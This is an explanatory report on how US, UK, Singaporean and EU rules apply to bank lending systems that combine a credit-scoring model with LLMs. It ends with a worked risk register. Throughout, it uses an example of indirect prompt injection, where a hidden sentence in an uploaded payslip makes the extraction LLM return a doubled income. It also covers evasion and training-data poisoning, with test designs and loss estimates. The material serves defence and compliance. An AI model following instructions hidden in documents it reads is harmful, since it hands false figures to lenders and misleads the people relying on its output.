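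The letter model may instead invent statements about fees, rates, account status and policies, a risk the OCC warns about and one that can arise without an attacker. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) treats such statements as a possible source of claims for unfair or deceptive practices. The safeguards it describes include limiting what the system may state automatically and verifying statements that could do more harm.

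A bank that uses an outside LLM generally remains responsible for how it is used. The OCC also considers suppliers' own suppliers. If the lender bought its payslip reader from a software company that relied on another company's LLM, an update to that LLM could change the reader's results, and the lender might have no contract with the company that made the update.

### How much force the framework has

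The framework imposes no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that its wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners are not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to decide how much SI risk they are willing to take.

An examiner who finds a weakness could still issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank is expected to correct. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC and FDIC adopted standards, effective 2 November 2026, that limit these findings to actual violations of banking or related law and imprudent practices that meet criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough on its own.

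Suppose an examiner finds that nobody at the lender compares extracted incomes with bank deposits. If personal loans are a small part of the business, the examiner might only raise the matter informally. If they are most of the business, the omission could put enough money at risk to meet the financial criteria, even before anyone had exploited it. The examiner would have to argue from the size of the potential loss, which gives the lender another reason to test how many rejected applicants would be approved with a doctored payslip.

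Law firms generally advise banks to prepare for questions based on the framework anyway. The firms sell help with this preparation, but the advice is reasonable. Crowell & Moring cites an October Reuters report that all three federal agencies were already asking about banks' AI controls, so the questions began before the OCC published its framework and extended beyond national banks.

Guidance for state-chartered banks is less settled. The April guidance applies to them, including its exclusion of generative AI, but the November framework is only for OCC examiners. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an AI framework for state examiners in September 2026. Examiners could therefore use different documents to question two banks with identical lending systems because one has a national charter and the other a state charter.

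### Was it right to exclude generative AI?

Critics complained soon after April that the agencies had left banks to work things out alone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, makes this argument, especially about agents. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but 2021 was before ChatGPT existed, so the percentage gives little indication of how many banks have been sued.

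Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks, especially because criminals target banks heavily. The agencies' footnote is consistent with this view. The disagreement is over whether a general instruction to manage risk is enough for a technology that banks are still learning to test.

In May, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies that issued the guidance, said it applied narrowly to traditional models and basic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that she expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. She also called for a review of whether the existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

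There is a technical case for the exclusion. Traditional validation tests a model at one point in time and relies on the same input giving the same output. An LLM may give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may change it between validations. The National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises these limits. If the agencies had extended the April principles to LLMs, banks might have written long validation reports on model versions that were no longer in use.

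The exclusion may also have mattered little at first. ProSight's *The OCC's Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks* quotes the OCC's finding this spring that banks mostly limited newer AI to specific uses with human accountability, mainly for productivity and customer service. The high adoption figures in the Cambridge survey are consistent with this because they include pilots. But a bank could easily class a payslip reader as a productivity tool even if it supplies the most important number in a credit decision.

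The case for exclusion is much stronger for the letter model than for the extraction model, because there is no single correct refusal letter to compare with a draft. Every payslip has a true income, so the lender can check the extraction model's outputs against it, set an acceptable error rate, monitor that rate after each update and demand evidence from the supplier. These ordinary steps in model risk management work even though the model is generative. The extraction model needs extra tests for hidden instructions, but the guidance still covers the scoring model, which needs extra tests for evasion.

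The OCC partly joins classical and generative models in its November component on model risk management, where it says some established principles may be useful for generative systems if adapted. The three agencies may go further. In April they planned to request information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the plan as a sign that formal guidance would follow.

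### One set of principles in Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23, which has applied since May 2024, defines a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative inputs or outputs. An LLM that drafts letters or reads payslips can therefore count as a model without a separate rule for generative AI.

The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of their model risk management to complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules are not models. The lender's approval rules might qualify. The deposit check is perhaps too simple, but a British validator would at least have both models in the same inventory. The PRA wants banks to use that inventory partly to identify dependencies between models.

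SS1/23 is also narrower because it applies only to banks with permission to use their own internal models to calculate regulatory capital, which excludes many smaller lenders. Banks within its scope should assess themselves against its principles at least once a year, whereas the OCC does not expect American banks to carry out a self-assessment.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it regulates. They cover all kinds of AI, including generative AI and agents. An institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Controls, such as those on data, testing, human oversight, suppliers and cybersecurity, would depend on that assessment. The final guidelines may differ.

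| | US guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 | PRA's SS1/23 | MAS proposals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models | Yes | Mostly left to the April guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI and agents | No | Yes | Yes, if they meet the definition of a model | Yes |
| Main users | Banks, especially above $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners | Banks with approved internal capital models | All financial institutions under MAS |
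| What determines the level of control | Inherent risk, exposure and purpose | Consequences, autonomy and human oversight | Materiality and complexity | Impact, complexity and reliance |

Reliance is a useful additional factor for a mixed system. The extraction model's task is simple, so a bank might rate its complexity as modest by LLM standards. But if no person or other source confirms the income, the lender relies completely on the model.

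The benefit of a single set of principles is organisational, because one inventory and one validation team make it more likely that someone will see both ends of the connection between a classical model and an LLM. A US bank can set up the same arrangement voluntarily, and nothing in either American document discourages it. A single set of principles does not make LLMs easier to validate. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables were working under a regime that joins the two kinds of model, and they still doubted that their traditional methods would last.

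### What a bank must report, and what an examiner may ask to see

Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires a bank to send anything to its supervisor. The OCC's reporting component mainly covers information for the bank's own managers, such as important uses of AI, changes, incidents and exceptions to controls. Morrison Foerster adds that notices already required by law or contract could apply to SI.

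The main US notice of this kind comes from a rule that the three federal agencies have applied since 2022. A bank must notify its primary federal regulator of a serious computer-security incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. A bank that determines this at 5 p.m. on a Friday has until 5 a.m. on Sunday. An email or telephone call is enough, and the bank does not have to use a set form or explain the cause.

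The rule defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The 36-hour duty applies only if the incident has also materially disrupted or degraded certain operations, or is reasonably likely to. Those operations include services to a material part of the bank's customers, business lines whose failure would cause a material loss, and activities whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

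One doctored payslip might meet the first threshold, since a false income in the lender's records arguably harms the integrity of its data, but it would fall far short of the second. Three hundred doctored applications for $10,000 each could cost a $5 billion bank up to $3 million, but the bank would probably still not have to notify the OCC unless it had to suspend a major line of lending. However, if the LLM supplier's service failed for two days and the lender could not process applications, the lender might have to notify the OCC even though nobody had attacked it.

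The rule also requires certain bank service providers to tell affected customers about disruptions that last, or are likely to last, four hours or more. It is unclear whether this would cover a general LLM supplier. Even if it does, an outage notice would not reveal an attack that makes an extraction model return false incomes without interrupting the service. The lender would need a contract that also requires notice of security failures and changes to the model.

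After finding a doctored payslip, a US bank is more likely to file a suspicious activity report, which it must send to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network about suspected crimes above certain amounts. The bank would report suspected fraud whether the applicant forged the visible income or hid an instruction to an LLM. A fraud team that described both as "false income" would meet its reporting obligation but might never tell the people who maintain the extraction model about the hidden instruction.

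Examiners can ask for much more than a bank has to report. They can legally inspect its records, so the lender could not refuse to discuss its LLMs on the ground that the November framework is voluntary. An examiner might ask for the model inventory, the approved purpose of each system, test results, records of human approvals and logs that let someone reconstruct a decision. The lender doesn't have to prepare these documents in the framework's format, but if it lacks any of them, it may have to tell the examiner.

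For the payslip, the most useful record would be a single log of the original file, the extracted income, the deposit figure, the model version and the final decision. It would let the lender find every loan affected by the same hidden sentence, decide whether the losses met the threshold for a 36-hour notice, and show an examiner how the false income passed from one model to the other. If each team kept only its own log, someone would first have to match the two sets of records, and the 36 hours don't start until the bank has determined what happened.

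## What the EU AI Act requires on file and after an incident

If the lender did business in the European Union, the law would determine more of what it keeps on file and has to report. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as LLMs, by their capabilities. Neither test depends on whether a model is predictive or generative, so both sets of rules can apply to one mixed system.

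### Which parts of the lending system the Act covers

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, or if it has one of the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. Annex III covers the creditworthiness of people, so it does not cover models that score companies. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

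| Part of the system | Likely position under the Act | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | High-risk | The lender |
| Extraction model | Part of the high-risk system, unless the lender can justify treating it separately | The lender |
| Letter model | Probably not high-risk, because it writes up a decision already made | The lender, with far fewer duties |
| A classifier that looks for doctored payslips | Outside the high-risk rules, as fraud detection | Nobody, under those rules |
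| The LLM underneath | General-purpose model | The LLM supplier |

Most duties fall on the provider. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. Because "putting into service" includes building a system for one's own use, the lender is both provider and deployer of its scoring model.

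The extraction model is harder to classify. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise come under Annex III, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, but only if they do not materially influence the decision. The Act's recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, and reading an income off a payslip fits that description. However, the income clearly does influence the decision materially. A lender that claimed the exemption anyway would have to document its reasoning beforehand and register the system in an EU database. Treating the two models as one high-risk system would be safer.

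Because of the fraud exception, the Act's security requirements apply to a credit scorer but not to a fraud classifier, even though dishonest applicants have as much reason to evade one as the other. The exception may no longer apply if the lender feeds the fraud score into the credit-scoring model, since the classifier then helps to evaluate creditworthiness.

### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

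| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including Article 73 on incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of their providers and deployers. It does not cover the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, which is in a different chapter, under Article 73. That duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, so it has begun before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The lender probably has nothing to report until December 2027, but this is not explicit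 in the amendments.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. The recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the scoring model each quarter on the same fields would probably not count, but having an LLM enter incomes in place of caseworkers probably would.

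### Does Article 15 cover prompt injection?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but sets no figure for any of them. Its robustness provisions cover errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems, such as an error caused by an honest applicant's smudged payslip.

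Article 15(5) deals with attackers. High-risk systems have to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
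- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its list is essentially one of attacks on classifiers and does not include prompt injection.

The words about inputs, read literally, still cover the doctored payslip, because the applicant designed it to make the extraction model return a false income. A supplier could reply that a model which follows an instruction has not made a mistake in the technical sense, and that "adversarial examples" usually means small changes to an ordinary input. That reply would not help the lender much, because the general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs applies whatever the attack is called, and the list only gives measures that a provider must include where appropriate.

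The lender might also argue that an applicant is an invited customer, not an unauthorised third party. That argument seems weak, because the lender authorised the applicant to upload a payslip, not to dictate the model's answer. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

This reading depends on where the lender draws the system's boundary. If the extraction model is a separate, exempt system, Article 15 applies only to the scoring model, which worked correctly. Someone would then have to argue that the scoring model should have resisted a false input from the lender's own software.

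### What Article 55 requires of the LLM supplier

The Act has a basic set of duties for general-purpose models and a stricter set, in Article 55, for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into the stricter group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The supplier of such a model has to:

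- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The testing under Article 55 is meant to find dangers to a whole society or market, such as help with building weapons. A supplier could fulfil all four duties and still sell a model that returns the wrong income from a doctored payslip. Article 15 covers whether an attacker can alter a particular system's outputs, and that duty stays with the lender.

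Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 does not require the supplier to send the lender a copy.

### What goes into the technical file

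The provider of a high-risk system has to write a technical file before putting the system into service and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Those that bear most on security and testing are:

- how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems;
- which pre-trained systems or outside tools the provider used, and how it integrated or modified them;
- how the software components feed into each other;
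- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the validation and testing procedures, the test data, and the measures of accuracy and robustness;
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the cybersecurity measures in place;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system in use;
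- the harmonised standards applied or, failing those, the other solutions adopted.

Annex IV's items on interaction and components are especially useful for a mixed system. A lender that completed them accurately would have to record that an LLM supplies the income figure to the scoring model, even if it regarded the LLM as a separate system. Annex IV doesn't explicitly require the lender to test the two together, but an official who read about the connection and then found only separate test reports would have reason to ask why the lender hadn't done so.

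Under Annex IV, the provider also chooses the robustness measure and has to explain why the performance measures suit the system. The lender could therefore file a certified result for part of the scoring model's behaviour and test results for the extraction model.

The lender writes this file itself, even though another company made the LLM. No one outside the lender has to approve it, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, but an authority can ask for the file later. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce.

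Where the Act requires outside assessment, it now separates classical machine learning from generative AI. The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes describing what each assessment body is competent to examine. One group covers machine learning other than generative AI, with separate codes for data types such as structured data, text and images. Generative systems have a single code, and agents come under "emerging" technologies. The maker of a medical device that combines a classifier with an LLM would presumably need an assessor competent in both.

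### What the LLM supplier must pass on

Most suppliers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The documentation covers the model's accepted uses, its input and output formats, and some information about the training data. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. Suppliers of systemic-risk models must also document their adversarial testing, but they do this for the AI Office, so the lender has no automatic right to see those results, even though they would help it most.

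Article 25(4) may help the lender more. The provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying a component must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text names AI models among those components. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model openly.

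A different rule applies if the lender buys a finished system, such as a general document assistant, and turns it into part of a credit scorer. The lender then becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. A lender would need all of these before using an LLM to process payslips. However, the original provider owes none of them if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a single line in the terms of use could be enough to do.

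The amendments also make breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. That should give a lender some leverage, although a small lender negotiating with a very large supplier may still get only the standard contract. The contract matters because the lender can't easily check for itself what it is getting. Zhou and colleagues found that customers needed a dishonest provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

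### Which incidents the lender must report

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text of July 2026, gives these limits:

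| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disrupted, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Someone has died | 10 days |
| Anything else | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, but they are outer limits. In the ordinary case, the provider has to report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have done so. It may send an incomplete report first. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A widespread infringement is, roughly, one that harms people's shared interests across several member states.

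The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would apply these terms. It published the draft in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025, and does not seem to have issued a final version.

Under the draft, a misclassification can count as an incident or malfunction, and it causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The causation can be indirect, as when a credit scorer wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. But a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, as when a credit scorer excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A single wrongful refusal would therefore meet the causation test but would not be serious enough to report.

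After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and changed log files. If the lender found a dishonest broker's loans in its records, it should copy the data and the model before deleting anything. The lender has less control over the LLM, because a supplier's routine update could remove the version that misread the payslips.

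### Attacks that go unreported

Under Article 73, even a skilful attack doesn't have to be reported unless it causes one of the four results.

If a caseworker catches the hidden sentence before the loan goes out, no harm has occurred and there is nothing to report. The draft mentions that the OECD calls such an event a "hazard" instead of an incident. A fraud ring that copies the scoring model has also caused no qualifying harm, at least until it uses the copy.

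A loan obtained with a doctored payslip probably doesn't have to be reported either. Nobody's rights suffered, so the only possible ground for reporting is serious harm to the lender's property. The draft describes this mainly as physical damage that leaves the property unable to serve its purpose and exceeds 5% of its purchase price. A bad loan has no purchase price and hasn't been physically damaged. The draft does mention economic impact and monetary value, so a very large loss might arguably count, but the wording was plainly not written with loan fraud in mind.

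The lender's response to the attack could be easier to classify. Suppose it refused every payslip in one payroll company's format, and that company's clients mostly employed workers from a particular ethnic group. Enough refusals would closely resemble the draft's example of a credit scorer that excludes a category of people. The lender would then have to report the discrimination but not the fraud that led to it.

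This is defensible for a law about health, safety and rights, and the Commission argues that without a filter the authorities would receive many reports that needed no action. But the authorities will learn little about attacks that mostly cost banks money. Using Article 73 reports to estimate how often people attack credit scorers would therefore give a figure that is much too low.

### The overlap with DORA

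Financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers their information systems, whether or not those systems use AI, and requires firms to report major incidents to their financial supervisor. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or meets at least two other thresholds. These thresholds cover the clients and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost, for which the threshold is €100,000.

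DORA requires faster reporting than Article 73. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

| Event | Report under the AI Act? | Report under DORA? |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker catches one doctored payslip | No | No |
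| 300 doctored payslips lead to €3 million in loans | Probably not | Possibly |
| A fraud ring copies the scoring model by submitting applications | No | Probably not |
| The LLM supplier's service fails and lending stops for two days | Probably not | Probably |
| Poisoned loan records make the scoring model refuse people from certain neighbourhoods | Yes, if on a large scale | Possibly |

The 300 payslips easily pass the cost threshold, and false incomes in the lender's records might count as a loss of data integrity. Under DORA, firms must also treat repeated incidents with the same apparent root cause as one major incident if together they meet the criteria. But a DORA incident has to compromise the security of an information system, and these applicants used the upload page as anyone else would, so a supervisor could see this as ordinary loan fraud. The lender would have a better case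 for treating it as a security incident if its records described the hidden instruction.

Article 73(9) reduces the duplication. If providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The article does not name DORA, but DORA is the obvious source of equivalent duties for a bank. If DORA qualifies, the lender no longer has to decide whether a bad loan counts as damage to property.

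A bank may well send both reports to the same authority, since the Act generally makes its financial supervisor responsible for its high-risk AI systems too. The amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, but excluded financial institutions' systems. A bank that built a credit scorer on an LLM it had trained itself would therefore still answer to its financial supervisor for that scorer.

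### The draft cybersecurity standard

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with Article 15. The ETSI standard on AI security does not provide this presumption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a harmonised standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, and published the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), in May. The German consultation closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In October, European Parliament Research reported that only a standard on quality management had been published and the others were still in development.

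The draft has one set of requirements for all high-risk systems. Its five main threats, from data poisoning to model flaws, come from Article 15(5). Each has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it, which together take up about eleven pages. Threats to generative models, including LLMs, share one undivided clause of about a page. The draft therefore gives little guidance on the lender's extraction model, though some of the general clauses also apply to it.

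Unlike the Act, the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection. The payslip counts as indirect because its instructions arrive in a document. It also fits the draft's definition of model evasion, an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. It might also count as data poisoning, which the draft extends to data used while the model is running. It fits poorly under "adversarial example", which CEN and CENELEC define as a small perturbation of a typical input. Because these categories overlap, two lenders could file the same attack under different clauses and follow different measures.

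The draft also has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, combined and red-team tests, and acceptance criteria. A test that sends doctored payslips through both models would fit among the combined tests. Providers may substitute other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the technical file. That flexibility suits LLMs, which have no general guarantee against injection, but a careless provider could use it to excuse many omissions.

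Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A company that sells credit-scoring software might use this route. The lender probably could not, because it built its scoring model for itself and never put it on the market.

### Whether the delay helps

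The European Parliament and Council justify the postponement by saying that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Pala (2026), reporting on the Council's vote of 29 June, describes similar worries among companies and member states about whether firms and regulators were ready. These concerns have some merit, because without a standard each lender would have had to guess which tests an authority would accept, and some would have paid consultants for files they later had to rewrite.

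In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Delays to the standards give some support to the complaint about time. The standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the new dates are fixed, so the high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is late again.

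The amendments postpone the rules equally for both kinds of model, but the case for waiting is stronger for LLMs than for classical models. Researchers have tested classifiers against evasion and poisoning for well over a decade, and a lender could have documented such tests for its scoring model by August 2026 without a new standard. Methods for testing LLMs are less settled, and the extra sixteen months would be worthwhile if the drafters used them to turn the draft's single page on generative AI into something an assessor could use.

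People who worry about borrowers have a different objection, which is that a later starting date exempts more existing systems. A lender that put its payslip reader and scoring model into service in November 2027 could run them without a technical file or a duty to report serious incidents, as long as it didn't significantly change their design. If it waited until January 2028, it would need the complete file on the first day.

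## A worked risk register for a mixed lending system

A lender that answers to a US examiner and writes an EU technical file needs many of the same facts for both. It can keep them in one risk register, which lists what could go wrong, who is responsible for each risk and what they have done about it. All the figures for the example lender are invented, so a real lender would have to replace them.

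### Components and trust boundaries

The register starts from a diagram of the system:

Applicant → website → extraction model → scoring model → approval rules → letter model → applicant

This chain has two other data sources. The scoring model is trained on past loan records, and the deposit check, which sits between the extraction and scoring models, uses salary payment records from the applicant's bank.

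A trust boundary is a point where a component acts on data that someone less trusted could have influenced.

| Transfer | What passes | Who could tamper with it | Trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant to website | Form fields, payslip file | The applicant, or the payroll company | Yes |
| Website to extraction model | Payslip text, lender's prompt | The same people, through the payslip | Yes |
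| Extraction model to scoring model | Monthly income | The applicant, through hidden text | Yes |
| Bank to deposit check | Salary payments | An applicant who stages payments | Yes |
| Loan records to training | Past loans and repayments | A dishonest broker or employee | Yes |
| Scoring model to approval rules | Probability of default | Only someone inside the lender's systems | No |
| Approval rules to letter model | Decision and reasons | Only someone inside the lender's systems | No |
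| Letter model to applicant | Letter | The applicant, if the model sees free text from the form | Yes |

An engineer drawing the system could easily mistake the transferred income figure for internal data because the lender's own software both sends and receives it, but the figure is still only the applicant's claim.

### Three register entries

The attack numbers come from NIST's March 2025 taxonomy and the July 2026 ATLAS data.

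| Field | Evasion of the scoring model | Poisoned training data | Payslip injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Website to scoring model | Loan records to training | Extraction model to scoring model |
| Attack path | Applicant changes the move-in date until the model approves | Broker plants fictitious "repaid" loans | Hidden sentence doubles the extracted income |
| Attack ID | NIST .022 or .025; ATLAS T0015 | NIST .024; ATLAS T0020 | NIST .015, linked to .022; ATLAS T0051.001; OWASP LLM05 |
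| Owner | Head of credit modelling | Manager of loan data | Head of lending operations |
| Control | Compare the date with the credit bureau's address history | Verify a sample of each broker's loans, then sign the dataset | Deposit check; a caseworker reviews differences above 10% |
| Test evidence | Every possible date tried on 2,000 refusals: 40 became approvals, 6 with the control | 60 false loans planted in a copy of the data: approvals of matching applicants rose from 20% to 35%, or to 23% with the control | 1,000 pairs of payslips: 60 extra approvals, 6 with the control |
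| Residual risk | Low; some applicants have no address history | Medium; a patient broker could repay the loans | $24,000 a year |
| Test again after | Retraining | A new broker, or retraining | Any change to the LLM, prompt, file software or scoring model |

The head of lending operations owns the payslip entry because that person manages both teams.

### What doctored payslips cost

Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and 0.5% of them, or 500, contain a hidden instruction. The instruction works on the extraction model 10% of the time, producing 50 false incomes. With their true incomes, 20% of those applicants would get a loan, and with the false ones 80% do, so the lender makes 40 loans instead of 10. It loses $8,000 on each of the 30 extra loans:

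100,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) × $8,000 = $240,000.

This assumes that none of the 30 borrowers repays. If 12 of them did, the loss would be $144,000.

The lender is considering two controls, the deposit check and a filter that looks for instructions in the payslip.

| Control | Share of successful attacks stopped | Extra bad loans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30 | $240,000 |
| Filter | 60% | 12 | $96,000 |
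| Deposit check | 90% | 3 | $24,000 |
| Both, if independent | 96% | 1.2 | $9,600 |

The 4% in the last row is the product of the two failure rates, 40% and 10%, which assumes that the controls fail independently. That is plausible for an applicant who copied a sentence from a forum, since wording that gets past the filter doesn't change a bank statement. It is less plausible for a fraud ring, which might reword the instruction and also pay false salaries into the account. If everyone who beats the deposit check can also beat the filter, the loss with both controls is $24,000, the same as with the deposit check alone.

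The filter saves $144,000 on its own. Once the deposit check is in place, it saves only $14,400 if the two are independent, and possibly nothing if they are not. If the filter also flags 1% of the 99,500 honest applications, and each review takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour, the reviews cost $9,950. Adding the filter might therefore save a little money or lose some.

The deposit check has false alarms too, because some applicants work overtime or split their pay between accounts. If it flags 5% of honest applicants, the reviews cost $49,750, still far less than the $216,000 it saves. It would also catch forged figures and misread payslips, which the calculation leaves out.

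### The least certain input

The lender can measure most of these inputs. If 20 out of 200 test payslips fool the extraction model, the true success rate is probably between 7% and 15%, which puts the loss between roughly $160,000 and $360,000. The share of hostile applications is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people hear about the trick.

| Hostile share | No control | Filter | Deposit check | Both, if independent |
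|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $24,000 | $9,600 | $2,400 | $960 |
| 0.5% | $240,000 | $96,000 | $24,000 | $9,600 |
| 5% | $2,400,000 | $960,000 | $240,000 | $96,000 |

If 0.05% of applications were hostile, the deposit check would cost more in reviews than it saved. It breaks even at a hostile share of about 0.12%, or one application in about 870. The lender can decide on the check by judging whether the share is above or below 0.12%, without estimating it precisely.

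The hostile share and the success rate could also rise together, because people share sentences that work. A popular sentence might succeed 80% of the time instead of 10%. At that rate, with a hostile share of 5%, the loss without controls would be $19.2 million. That possibility is a good reason to have the check in place early, even if the expected saving this year is modest.

### Two passed tests and a failed system

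Suppose the LLM team sends 1,000 doctored payslips to the extraction model and reports a pass because every answer is a number between $0 and $20,000. The scoring team changes the income in 1,000 applications by up to 10% and also reports a pass, because 20 decisions change and its limit is 50.

An applicant who earns $3,000 a month uploads a payslip with a hidden sentence, and the extraction model returns $6,000. That figure is within the permitted range, so it is consistent with the LLM team's result, but it is 100% above the true income, far outside the changes that the scoring team tried. The scoring model approves a loan that it would have refused at $3,000.

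In the earlier notation, *g(d)* is the income extracted from payslip *d*, and *d′* is the doctored version. The LLM team tested whether *g(d′)* was a valid number. The scoring team tested whether decisions were stable when the income moved by no more than 10%. The two results would fit together only if someone had also shown that

|*g(d′)* − *g(d)*| ≤ 0.1 × *g(d)*.

Nobody can guarantee that for an LLM, but the deposit check comes close. It sends any income that differs from the deposits by more than 10% to a caseworker, so as long as the deposits are genuine, the scoring model makes automatic decisions only within the range its team tested.

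A stricter test of the extraction model would count wrong incomes and find 100 in 1,000. That is more useful, but it still doesn't tell the lender how many wrong incomes turn into loans. For that, it needs to test the whole chain:

1. Choose 1,000 past applications with known incomes, from the kinds of applicant who would have a reason to cheat.
2. Make two payslips for each that look identical on screen, and hide an instruction in one of them.
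3. Send both through a copy of the live system, from the upload page to the approval rules. Include the software that turns the file into text.
4. Record the extracted income, the result of the deposit check, the score, the decision and the version of each component.
5. Count the pairs in which the system refuses the clean payslip and approves the doctored one. Subtract any pairs that go the other way, because an LLM's answers can vary by chance.
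6. Compare the result with a limit set in advance.

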